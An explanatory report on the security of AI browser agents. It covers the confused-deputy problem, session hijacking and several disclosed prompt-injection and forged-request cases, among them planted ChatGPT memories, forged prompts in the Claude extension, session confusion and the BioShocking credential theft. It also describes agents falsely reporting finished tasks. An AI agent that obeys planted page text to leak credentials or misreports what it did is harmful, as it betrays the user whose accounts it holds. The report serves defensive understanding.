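# Security and reliability of AI agents that operate browsers and computers

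## How browser agents work and what protects the accounts they use

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a graphical interface by observing it and issuing clicks, keystrokes and other input. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works in a web browser. The user describes a task, such as booking an appointment or paying a bill, in ordinary language, and the agent visits websites, reads them, and fills in and submits forms. By December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered browser agents.

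Many of the tasks people want to delegate require a login, so a useful agent tends to work inside its user's accounts. An outsider who can influence the agent can therefore use the user's access. Companies try to limit this danger by asking the user to approve risky actions, which helps only if people read what they approve. Agents can also be unreliable, because websites change, and an agent that misreads a changed page may do the wrong thing, or nothing, and still report success. Both the security and reliability problems come from the agent's design, in which a model chooses each action based on whatever page it is viewing.

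### The agent loop

Suppose a woman asks her browser agent to pay this month's electricity bill from her bank account. The software around the model, which developers call a framework, runs a loop:

1. The framework captures the current page and sends it to the model along with the task.
2. The model picks an action: open an address, click a button, type an amount, or declare the task finished.
3. The framework carries out that action in the live browser.
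4. The page responds, perhaps with a new form or a warning, and the framework captures the result and returns to the model.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as ending when the agent has completed the task, can make no progress or decides to stop. In the basic version, the model judges which of these has happened, and nothing outside it checks whether the electricity company received the payment.

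*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) defines the task as an instruction that the user gives once, at the start. Unless the agent stops to ask a question, everything the model reads after that comes from websites, so after ten steps it may have read one sentence from its user and many thousands of words from strangers.

The loop is also slow by a computer's standards. The model can take several seconds to choose an action, and the page may change before the click arrives. For example, a price may refresh or a banner may appear.

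### Screenshots and page text

Frameworks show a page to the model in two main ways, one of which is as text. A browser holds every page as a tree of elements (headings, links, buttons, input fields) called the Document Object Model (DOM), and the framework can give the model that tree, or a simplified version of it, as text. The model can then name the exact element it wants, such as the button labelled "Pay", and the framework activates that element wherever it is on the screen.

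The tree conveys appearance badly. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Web* that an agent relying on the DOM alone may misunderstand content that exists only visually, such as a loaded image or an advertisement. A page's structure can also contain text that the site never displays, so the model may read words that its user cannot see on the same page.

The other way is to send the model a screenshot, and the model typically returns coordinates to click. A screenshot preserves the layout and works for anything a person could look at, including desktop programs that have no DOM. But the model has to locate the button in the image, and a small error or shift in the layout puts the click on whatever is next to it. The model can also read text inside pictures, so an advertiser can pass words to the model in an image as easily as in a paragraph.

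Many frameworks combine the stable names in the page structure with the visual evidence of the screenshot. This makes the agent more capable, but Shapira and colleagues add that it also widens the attack surface, since each channel gives an outsider another way to put text before the model.

### Where the agent runs

How much damage a misled agent can do depends largely on whose browser it is driving.

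| Where the agent runs | Signed-in accounts at the start | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Built into the user's browser | Those the user already has open there | Auto browse in Google Chrome |
| Extension added to the user's browser | Those the user already has open there | ChatGPT extension, Claude for Chrome |
| Separate browser or profile on the user's computer | None until someone signs in there | Built-in browser of the ChatGPT desktop app |
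| Remote machine | None until someone signs in there | ChatGPT's cloud browser |

An agent that runs as a browser extension is the most closely integrated with the user's browser, and therefore exposes the most. Shapira and colleagues describe the extension as inheriting the browser's full trust, including active sessions and, with the right permissions, local files. A clean browser on the same computer starts without cookies or saved passwords, but the agent can still reach files on the disk. Running the agent on a remote machine blocks access to the user's disk too.

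OpenAI offers several of these arrangements. Its built-in browser keeps separate state, and OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs people to the Chrome extension when a task needs their existing profile, cookies and signed-in session. The built-in browser is safer, but the extension is more convenient because it can use accounts the user is already signed in to. The extension can also ask for the user's browser history, which may include search terms, internal company addresses and activity from other signed-in devices. OpenAI warns that misleading page content can increase the risk of the agent copying that data somewhere unintended, and it requires the agent to ask each time before accessing the history.

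Remote agents started without access to users' accounts but have been gaining it. When OpenAI launched its cloud browser in July 2026, it worked only on public pages, and a task stopped if a site required a login, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. On 25 August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced that the cloud browser could work on some signed-in websites. The user types the password into a form that the model does not see, and the session may remain signed in for later tasks. On 2 December, OpenAI let its dots, always-on agents with their own cloud browser, sign in with passwords the user has already saved. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires.

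Remote agents can now be signed in to a user's accounts, but isolation still provides some protection. A dot cannot access the tabs open on its owner's laptop, and a user who has signed it in to one shop has exposed only that shop's account.

During 2026, browser agents moved into the browsers people already had. A year earlier, attention was on new browsers built around an agent, such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working, and Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) reported that Comet was losing momentum and that a third contender, Dia, was narrowing its focus to business customers. OpenAI's extension gained support for Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi at the end of August. Rijo's *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to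 fill forms and send messages* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in October that the extension could operate a user's open Chrome tabs, where the user has typically already signed in.

Google's auto browse reached Android phones in the United States in August, according to *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026). Google extended it to a cheaper subscription tier in the United States and India on 4 December, according to *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026). Several experiments from early 2026 used Atlas or Comet, so their exact results apply to products that have since closed or declined. But the arrangement they tested, an agent inside the user's own signed-in browser, has become more common.

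### What a website recognises

The basic web protocol does not link one request to the next. When the woman with the electricity bill signs in to her bank with her password and a code from her phone, the bank's server therefore gives her browser a session cookie. This is a small secret that the browser stores and sends back with each later request so that the bank can recognise her. The session is the period in which the bank treats requests from her browser as coming from her, and it lasts until she signs out or the bank lets it expire.

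The password and the phone code protect the account only at sign-in. After that, the site relies on the session cookie, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* notes that such a cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor. The cookie also doesn't show whether a person or an agent clicked. If the agent presses "Pay" in the user's browser, the bank receives a request with a valid session, just as if the user had pressed it.

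Browsers separate websites by origin, which is the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), host name and port (a number that identifies a service on the host). Under the same-origin policy, a script on a page from one origin cannot read the content of a page from another. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in the next. The policy stops the malicious site from reading the bank's page or its cookies.

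The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but a browser agent operates from outside the pages, much as the user does. It can read something on one origin and then act on another, which is often what its user wants ("find the amount in my email and pay it"). Hossen therefore describes the agent as a channel between origins that the browser otherwise separates.

That channel becomes dangerous through prompt injection, which is text in a page, message or file that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. Conventional software keeps commands separate from data, but a language model receives the user's task and the page's content together and has to work out from context which instructions to follow. It often gets this right, but an attack can succeed when it doesn't. Attackers can plant such text without breaking into anything, because product reviews, forum comments, advertisements and shared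 documents all put strangers' words on pages that agents read.

Shapira and colleagues tested such attacks on four agents in 2025 and achieved success rates of 80% to 100%. Models have improved a great deal since, so those figures do not measure how vulnerable current products are. Vendors still do not claim to have fixed the vulnerability. OpenAI lists its defences for dots and says, in a passage that Xcelcor quotes, that they reduce the risk "but they do not eliminate it."

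### The confused deputy

This kind of problem had a name in computer security before the web existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a separate directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records.

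Users could also name a file for the compiler's optional debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that file's directory, the operating system let it open the file for writing, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Every component had behaved as designed. The user's own permissions didn't matter, because the compiler's permissions, granted for another purpose, were sufficient. Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse that one file name, but other sensitive files were stored in the same place, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. The rules for opening a file kept growing, until his last written version needed fourteen logical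 "ands" and "ors".

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and its caller's, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when it holds authority from one party and another party leads it to use that authority on the wrong object. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. To send output to a particular file, a user would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, so only someone who already had the right to write to the billing records could send output there.

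Hossen applies the analysis to browser agents. The agent acts with the authority of the user's session, but the page tells it which link to open, which button to press or which account to pay. This closely matches Hardy's story, in which the compiler's own caller named the wrong file. The browser agent's case is worse because its caller is an innocent user, and the target is named by a third party whose text is on the page.

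The compiler was also predictable, since an engineer could in principle list every place where it opened a file, whereas a model chooses what to do anew at each step. Training the model to recognise suspicious text makes it more careful, but it still has the user's full authority while it reads text written by a stranger.

### Three attacks on one bank session

People use "session hijacking" for at least three different attacks. The woman with the electricity bill can illustrate all of them. She has signed in to her bank, and a thief wants her money.

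In the oldest sense of session hijacking, a thief copies a user's session cookie, for instance with malicious software on her computer, and uses it in his own browser. If the cookie is for her bank's website, the site accepts it and lets him in. He can then read her statements and attempt anything she could, even from another country and with her browser closed, until the session ends. For this reason, when OpenAI closed Atlas, it told administrators to remind people to treat cookie and session files as sensitive data. A remote agent that stays signed in adds another place where such a cookie is stored.

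The thief can also use the cookie without stealing it, through cross-site request forgery. The woman visits a page he controls while her bank session is open, and the page makes her browser send the bank a request to transfer money. The browser attaches her cookie, as it generally does with requests to the bank, and a bank with no defence accepts the transfer. The thief never learns the cookie's value, and the same-origin policy still stops him from reading the bank's reply, so he has to know in advance what request to send. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, with the browser as the deputy. Websites have standard defences that tie each request to their own pages.

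In the newest variant, the thief plants text on a web page and the agent's model treats it as an instruction. The woman asks her agent to compare electricity tariffs, and one of the pages it reads contains the thief's text. The agent then goes to the bank's site, where she is already logged in, and fills in the transfer form, so the thief needs neither a stolen secret nor a forged request. Unlike a forged request, this attack can take several steps, adapt to what the agent finds, and extract information as well as trigger actions. It works only if the agent is running and the model follows the text, and it may also face a confirmation prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before it happens.

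A defence against one of these attacks can be useless against another. If a bank ties a session to one device, a copied cookie does not work on another device, but a misled agent is already on the right one. Checking that a request came from the bank's genuine form stops many forgeries but, as Hossen observes, cannot distinguish the agent's request from the user's, because the agent loaded and submitted the genuine form.

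### Failing without an error

An agent can also fail its user when no attacker is involved. Before language models, companies automated tasks on websites with scripts that follow a fixed list of steps, written for tools such as Selenium and Puppeteer. Suppose a bank redesigns its payment page and adds a second screen on which customers must confirm the amount. A script written to find a receipt at that point stops with an error, so whoever runs it knows that the bill is unpaid.

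A browser agent doesn't follow a fixed list of steps, which is usually its great advantage. It reads the new screen, works out that it must confirm the payment, and carries on. But it sometimes misreads the screen. For example, it may mistake the summary of payee and amount for a receipt and tell the woman that it has paid her bill. The bank shows no error because its system registers only an unfinished form, so she finds out when the electricity company writes to her. This is a silent failure, one that neither the interface nor the agent reports to the user. The agent's message is a false completion, a declaration that a task is finished when the required change was not made.

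Scripts can fail silently too, for example when a button keeps its old name in the page's code but now does something different. But a script tends to halt when it encounters something unexpected, while an agent tends to interpret what it sees and continue, so it presents its mistakes as confidently as its successes.

An agent can also appear to have failed when it has succeeded. When OpenAI launched its cloud browser, it listed as a known issue that the final screenshot could appear blank even though the agent had completed the task. It advised people to check the result before trying again. Someone who retried because of a blank screenshot might have made the same booking twice.

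The most readily available remedy is a record of what the agent did. In December 2026, OpenAI gave dots an activity view that lists the steps of each task, and Xcelcor recommends checking it once a week. A user who checks weekly might not notice an unpaid bill or an unrequested payment for days.

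## Forged requests: the October 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's memory

In October 2025, LayerX, a browser security company, reported that a malicious web page could write instructions into ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts about a user, such as a name or a dietary preference, from one chat to the next. The page used cross-site request forgery, which exploited the victim's signed-in session without stealing her credentials. Web developers have known about this kind of attack for more than twenty years and have good defences against it. The AI model was involved only later, when it treated the planted text as something the user had wanted it to remember.

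### How websites stop forged requests

According to LayerX, attackers typically forge requests to change a password, transfer money or make a purchase. The attacker has to know the whole request in advance, and form tokens make that impossible. When a bank's server sends a customer its transfer form, it puts a long random value, the token, in a hidden field, and it accepts a transfer only if the same value comes back with it. A thief's page can still make her browser submit a transfer, and the browser may still attach her cookie. But the thief doesn't know the token, and his page can't read it from the bank's form. Developers have to add this check to every action that changes something, and missing one leaves that action open to forgery.

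Cookie rules are another defense against forged requests. A website's developers can use a setting called SameSite to control whether browsers attach its cookie to requests that begin on other websites. Under the strict version, browsers never do, so a customer who follows a link from her email to her bank appears to be signed out. Under the more common "lax" version, browsers attach the cookie when she follows an ordinary link but not when another site submits a form. Chrome has used the lax version by default since 2020.

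A "site" in this rule is broader than an origin and generally includes every subdomain. A page at help.bank.example counts as the same site as bank.example, even if another company runs the help pages. A script planted there could send requests to the bank with the customer's cookie attached.

Neither defence stops a misled agent, which works on the bank's own pages.

### What LayerX found

In LayerX's account, a signed-in ChatGPT user clicks a link to a malicious page, which makes her browser send ChatGPT a request that adds hidden instructions to her ChatGPT memory. According to Underhill (2025) in *LayerX Exposes Critical Flaw in OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, the request goes to ChatGPT's backend servers, which accept it because it carries her credentials. The next time she asks ChatGPT something, the model reads the hidden instructions along with her question.

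This makes the forgery much more useful to an attacker than it would be on most websites. A forged bank transfer happens once and appears on the customer's statement, but a forged memory can influence every later chat while the chats look normal. ChatGPT stores memories with the account, so the instructions also follow the user across computers and browsers. They stay until she finds and deletes them in the settings, according to The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser Exploit Lets Attackers Plant Persistent Hidden Commands* (2025).

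LayerX demonstrated the effect using the example of a programmer who asks ChatGPT to write code from a loose description. With the planted memory in place, ChatGPT wrote a script that also fetched more code from a server the attacker controlled. ChatGPT added a warning, but LayerX describes it as a sidenote that a user could easily miss. LayerX says ChatGPT may block the attempt in other cases.

LayerX says the flaw lets attackers "execute remote code", which in security usually means running a program on the victim's machine without the victim's help. In the demonstration, ChatGPT only produced a dangerous script, and the programmer still had to run it. The danger is real because programmers routinely run generated code, but someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals is not exposed to it in the same way.

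LayerX responsibly withheld the technical details to prevent others from repeating the attack, so outsiders can't tell which defence ChatGPT lacked. LayerX writes only that the user's browser holds "an authentication cookie or token". The difference matters because browsers attach cookies automatically, whereas a website's own scripts usually have to add a token, and another site's page can't make them do so. Later news reports relied on LayerX's description, and LayerX has a commercial interest in persuading companies that browsers need extra protection.

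### Whether it was a flaw in Atlas

OpenAI's Atlas browser was about a week old at the time, and most coverage treated the finding as a flaw in Atlas. SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas susceptible to Tainted Memories exploit* placed the vulnerability in the browser. Hackread's *‘ChatGPT Tainted Memories’ Exploit Enables Command Injection in Atlas Browser* attributed it to how Atlas reads web content and stores it as memory. LayerX encouraged this reading by presenting its discovery as the first vulnerability affecting Atlas.

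LayerX's own explanation contradicts it. LayerX writes that the vulnerability "affects ChatGPT users on any browser", and ITPro's *Cyber researchers have already identified several big security vulnerabilities on OpenAI's Atlas* repeats this despite its headline. Hackread's explanation also describes a different attack, in which Atlas reads hidden instructions on a page and saves them. That would be prompt injection, which requires the AI to process the page. In a request forgery, the browser sends the request whether or not any AI has processed the page. The fault was therefore in ChatGPT's servers, which accepted a change to the user's memory that the user had not made.

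LayerX gives two reasons why Atlas users were nevertheless more exposed. The first is that Atlas signs users in to ChatGPT by default, so the credentials used in the attack are always present. This probably makes little difference to people who use ChatGPT every day in Chrome, because they tend to stay signed in there too.

The other reason is that Atlas was bad at blocking malicious pages. LayerX tried 103 real attacks, including phishing pages, which trick people into giving away passwords or other secrets. Atlas stopped only 5.8% of them, against 53% for Microsoft Edge, 47% for Chrome and 46% for Dia. Perplexity's Comet and Genspark, another AI browser, each stopped 7%. LayerX concludes that Atlas users were "up to 90% more vulnerable" to phishing. By its figures, Atlas let through about twice as many attacks as Edge and 1.8 times as many as Chrome, so the claim is roughly right for that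 test. But the test did not measure the memory flaw, which also affected Chrome users who were signed in to ChatGPT and reached the malicious page.

Other researchers had planted text in ChatGPT's memory without Atlas. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) covered one such attack a year before the browser existed. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes another, in which the attacker puts text in places such as a blog's comment section. ChatGPT reads web pages with a separate model that has no access to the user's memories, but Tenable's researchers found a way to insert memories anyway. Tenable listed the flaw as unpatched.

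These attacks used prompt injection rather than forged requests, so blocking one method would not have blocked the other. All of them exploited the way text saved to ChatGPT's memory influences later chats, regardless of who put it there. Closing Atlas in August 2026 would not have removed a planted memory, because the memory belonged to the user's ChatGPT account.

### OpenAI's response

LayerX says it reported the flaw to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly or announced a date for a fix, so it is unclear whether or when it fixed the flaw.

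When Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI about the security of Atlas more generally, shortly before LayerX's disclosure, the company referred the magazine to comments by its chief information security officer. He had written that "prompt injection remains a frontier, unresolved security problem", according to iTnews' *Researchers find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas agentic browser*. That is a fair description of prompt injection, but it doesn't explain a forged request, which developers have had reliable defences against for years. OpenAI could block the attack LayerX found without improving its model, by making its servers reject any change to memory that did not start on ChatGPT's own pages.

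Fortune also mentions a logged-out mode, in which the Atlas agent works without the user's account credentials. This limits what a misled agent can do on other websites, but it probably would not have helped here, because the attack began when the user herself clicked a link while signed in to ChatGPT. According to iTnews, OpenAI told business customers not to use Atlas with regulated, confidential or production data.

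Underhill recommends requiring people to sign in to AI services again periodically and clearing browser cookies regularly. Both measures shorten the time in which a forged request can succeed, but neither removes instructions already in memory. To remove those, users have to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

Underhill also advises keeping work and personal accounts separate, which would stop a memory planted in a personal account from reaching a work one. This became easier in March 2026, when Atlas added support for several ChatGPT accounts, each with its own cookies and browser profile, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026).

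### Forged prompts in Anthropic's Chrome extension

A flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, which had more than 3 million users, had a similar cause. In March 2026, Koi, a company that sells tools for monitoring browser extensions, disclosed that any website could have sent the extension a prompt as if the user had typed it. The user only had to visit a malicious page, without clicking or approving anything.

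Anthropic had built the extension to accept prompts from its own web pages so that it could run a demonstration for new users. The extension checked where each prompt came from, but it accepted any subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from bots, written by another company, Arkose Labs. An outdated version of the CAPTCHA was still online, and it had a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an outsider run a script as part of someone else's page. A malicious website could exploit the flaw to make its prompt appear to come from Anthropic.

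As with the flaw in ChatGPT's memory, the software around the model failed before the model had anything to judge. But the result was more immediate, because the Claude extension can navigate websites and act on them. In its demonstration, Koi stole a token that gave lasting access to the user's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. Koi says an attacker could also have exported the user's chats or sent emails as the user.

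The flaw also bypassed a common defence against prompt injection, which is to train a model to be suspicious of instructions it finds on web pages. This prompt instead appeared in the extension's sidebar as a request to Claude from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey.

Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. (The Hacker News dates the report to 27 December.) On 15 January 2026, Anthropic released a fix that made the extension accept prompts only from the exact origin https://claude.ai, instead of from the whole claude.ai site. Three days later, Koi confirmed that its attack no longer worked and advised users to check that they had version 1.0.41 or higher.

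Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension remained at risk while the CAPTCHA was vulnerable. Koi told Arkose Labs on 3 February, and Arkose Labs fixed its component on 19 February. After a final test on 24 February, Koi considered all the issues resolved. The extension's users had depended on code from a company many of them had probably never heard of, and protecting all of them took 55 days from Koi's first report.

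Forged prompts can also come from other extensions in the same browser. CyberScoop reported that LayerX had found that any other extension, even one without special permissions, could give the Claude extension hidden instructions. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (September 2026) described BragJack, a set of demonstrations in which a malicious extension that the user had already installed took control of AI assistants in five browser products.

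### Session confusion

An attacker can also make a browser agent sign its user in to the wrong account. The security firm Trail of Bits calls this session confusion in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026. Its researchers built a web page containing a prompt injection and a sign-in link for an account they controlled. Some websites email such links to customers instead of asking for a password, and whoever opens the link is signed in. When a user asked the agent to summarise the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed the user in to the researchers' account.

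Suppose an attacker uses session confusion to log a woman into his account at an online shop. The page looks the same as usual, so she saves her card details and home address, and the attacker can read them when he next opens the account. An ordinary forged request uses the victim's access to her own account, whereas session confusion relies on her entering information into someone else's.

The usual defences do little against this. SameSite rules protect a cookie that the user already has, but here the shop issues a new one. Form tokens don't help because the link is genuine. A shop could accept a sign-in link only in the browser that requested it, but this would inconvenience customers who request the link on a laptop and open the email on a phone.

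Trail of Bits explains session confusion with a model of four trust zones, areas that software should keep apart. The first is the chat context, which contains the conversation and the agent's working state. The second is the third-party servers that run the AI model. The third is the browsing origins, the websites the user visits, each with its own private data. The fourth is the external network, which is everything else, including pages and documents that attackers control. The firm sorts violations into four classes by how data crosses between these zones.

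| Violation | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injection | Untrusted text enters the chat context | The agent reads a malicious PDF |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the chat context | The agent reads the user's messages |
| Reverse context in | Data from the chat context changes the user's state in the browser or on a website | The agent signs the user in to an account |
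| Context out | Data from the chat context leaves in a request to the outside | The agent sends the user's name to an attacker |

The classes are useful because the harm depends on how they combine. Injection alone let the researchers make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Combining injection with "reverse context in" produced session confusion and let them fill a user's browsing history with sites she had not chosen to visit. An attacker who combines injection, "context in" and "context out" can take private data from a site where the user is signed in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers for this danger.

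Trail of Bits demonstrated these attacks on real products but gives no success rates. It doesn't name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure, so users can't tell from its work whether their own browser was vulnerable or has since improved.

The firm's simplest remedy is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies or history. A malicious sign-in link would then affect only the separate browser, and the user would still be in her own account at the shop. But the agent could no longer use the accounts she is signed in to. Asking her to sign in again when a task requires it would restore some of that ability but would be less convenient.

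For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The software would list the origin of every page and file that had entered the chat. If the list were empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. If it contained one origin, the agent could send requests only to that origin. If it contained two or more, the agent could send none, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model. This rule would prevent the session confusion attack, because an agent that had read the malicious page could not open a sign-in link for another website.

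The rule as written would prevent many ordinary tasks, although Trail of Bits describes the approach as flexible. An agent that had read the amount of a bill in the user's email could not go to her bank to pay it. It also could not compare the prices of two electricity companies and then sign up with one.

The proposed rule would also only partly protect users on websites that display messages from strangers. In another demonstration, Trail of Bits sent a user a malicious direct message on Instagram. When she asked her agent to summarise her messages, it leaked the names of her contacts or parts of her conversations. The rule would stop the agent from sending this information to an outside server. But the attacker's message and the user's private data share an origin, so an agent that could write messages on Instagram could still send the information to the attacker there.

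## Stolen cookies and leaked credentials: the June 2026 test of six browser agents

In June 2026, LayerX, the company that had disclosed the flaw in ChatGPT's memory, reported that six browser agents had copied a username and password from a signed-in account and given them to an attacker. LayerX called the technique BioShocking, after a video game whose hero obeys commands because he believes in a false reality. During 2026, Google and a few websites introduced a defence that makes copied session cookies expire quickly, but it doesn't protect leaked passwords.

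### What the six agents leaked

LayerX tested five browsers (OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser and Sigma Browser) and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. In each test, the user opened a malicious page and asked the agent to play the game on it. The game's fictional scenario led the agent to the user's work repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The agent could read the repository because the user was signed in. All six agents copied the credentials they found and sent them to the attacker.

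Press accounts differ on what the agents took. Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026) mentions passwords in its headline, while SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* refers to SSH credentials. SSH is a system for logging in to another computer over a network, using either a password or a key file. LayerX's own page describes "SSH login credentials" and then says that the attacker received the username and password. The agents therefore copied a password for a remote computer. LayerX doesn't mention a key file or passwords saved in the browser.

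LayerX used a plain text file in a controlled test environment, so nobody lost a real password. Some real repositories do contain passwords, though programmers are supposed to keep them out. LayerX warns that an attacker could direct the agent to any other site where the user is signed in, including a company's internal tools.

LayerX doesn't say how many times it ran the test on each product or which models the products used, so its result is not a success rate. LayerX argues that an agent that believes it is playing a game applies the game's logic to everything it does. This is hard to check because LayerX doesn't report asking the same agents to copy the same file without a game. Malwarebytes, a security company, offers a simpler explanation: the model treats credentials as "just another page to read and more fields to copy". If so, a more ordinary pretext might also have worked on some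 of the agents.

The game did make the model's task harder. An agent can ignore any instructions on a page when summarising it, but it has to follow a game's instructions to play. It has to judge which ones fall within the user's request, and an instruction to open an employer's private code plainly doesn't.

LayerX recommends that agents ask for permission before reading data from a signed-in account. This would have given the user a chance to stop the theft, but an agent that works in email all day would ask so often that the user might stop reading the requests. LayerX also recommends letting users restrict what an agent can do during a task. An agent confined to the game's website could not have opened GitHub, even if the game had fooled it.

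### Which vendors fixed the flaw

| Product | When LayerX reported the flaw | Outcome according to LayerX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Perplexity closed or ignored the report |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Anthropic's patch failed |

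Only OpenAI fixed the flaw. LayerX doesn't date the fix, which could have come at any time between its report to OpenAI in October 2025 and publication in June 2026. Malwarebytes writes that LayerX told all six vendors in October, but LayerX's own list shows that it told Anthropic in January.

These dates also mean that LayerX found the flaw in five of the products about eight months before it published. The findings may therefore be of little use in judging the models those products used by the summer of 2026. Atlas, the one product with a working fix, closed in August, and LayerX did not test the ChatGPT extension that OpenAI now offers for the same work. Anthropic took its own extension out of beta that month with built-in defences against prompt injection, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). LayerX has not said whether BioShocking works on that version.

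### The one-time code in Comet

Brave, which makes a competing browser, had demonstrated a similar theft in August 2025. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes a user who asked Comet to summarise a Reddit post, unaware that one of the comments contained hidden instructions. Comet followed them without any further input from her. It looked up the email address for her Perplexity account, read a one-time sign-in code in her Gmail, and posted both on Reddit, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

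Websites email such codes on the assumption that only the account's owner can read her mailbox. An agent with access to the mailbox breaks that assumption for every site that uses email to sign people in or reset passwords. The user doesn't have to be signed in to the site the attacker wants to enter.

Chaikin and Kaul Sahib say the flaw arose because Comet sent the page to its model without distinguishing the user's request from the website's text. They recommend marking page content as untrusted and checking each proposed action against what the user asked for. They also want browsers to keep agent features separate from ordinary browsing, since summarising a Reddit discussion doesn't require access to email.

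Perplexity responded quickly at first. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and two days later Perplexity acknowledged it and released a fix. The next day, Brave found the fix incomplete. Brave's tests on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, but after publishing its account on 20 August, Brave found that Perplexity still had not fully blocked this kind of attack and reported it again. When LayerX reported BioShocking that October, Perplexity closed the report without a fix.

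Kaul Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas. Atlas still leaked the credentials in LayerX's test, so those measures were not enough on their own.

### What a stolen cookie gives a thief

A copied session cookie lets a thief skip sign-in, because the site issued it after the account's owner had passed every check. A thief with only a password or a one-time code still has to sign in, and the site may ask for something else. Cookie theft defeats even passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret key and are very hard to steal through a fake sign-in page (Helme, 2026, *Device Bound Session Credentials*). The copied cookie works until it expires, which can take weeks (Balliauw, 2026, *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core*).

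Browsers hide many cookies from the scripts on web pages. A script can never read another site's cookies, and a site can also hide its own from scripts by marking them HttpOnly. The browser still sends HttpOnly cookies with each request to the site. If an attacker plants a script on a bank's website, the script can't copy a customer's HttpOnly session cookie, but it can still send requests from her browser while the page is open.

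Malicious software on the customer's computer isn't bound by this rule. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) of Google explain that such software can read the files and memory where a browser keeps its cookies. They conclude that no operating system can reliably prevent this with software alone. The malicious software can also wait for her to sign in to more accounts.

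A browser agent's model usually has access only to the page, which doesn't display HttpOnly cookies. The software around the model may have much wider access. An extension with the right permission can read a site's cookies, including HttpOnly ones, and so can a program that controls the browser through its debugging tools. An attacker who takes over that software may not need to manipulate the model. The Hacker News reported that some of the BragJack demonstrations, in which a malicious extension took control of AI assistants, could reach files and browser data.

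Companies can disagree about how much access a product gives its agent. The security company SquareX said that built-in extensions in Perplexity's Comet browser could run commands on the user's computer, which browsers normally forbid. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* reported that Perplexity rejected the claim.

A remote agent that keeps its user signed in stores her cookies on the provider's machines, where malicious software on her laptop can't copy them. But the provider then stores many people's cookies, so one break-in could expose far more accounts than an infected laptop would. The remote session can also stay open after she signs out on her own computer, unless the website lets her end all her sessions at once.

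### Tying a session to one device

Device-bound session credentials (DBSC) are a defence against copied cookies. They work as follows:

1. When the user signs in, her browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key in a security chip that won't release it, and gives the public key to the website.
2. The website issues a session cookie that lasts only a short time.
3. When the cookie expires, the browser proves to the website that it holds the private key, and the website issues a new cookie.

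Malicious software can still copy the cookie, but the copy soon expires, and a thief on another computer can't renew it. The W3C draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials*, says the aim is to force malicious software to act on the victim's device, where it is easier to detect.

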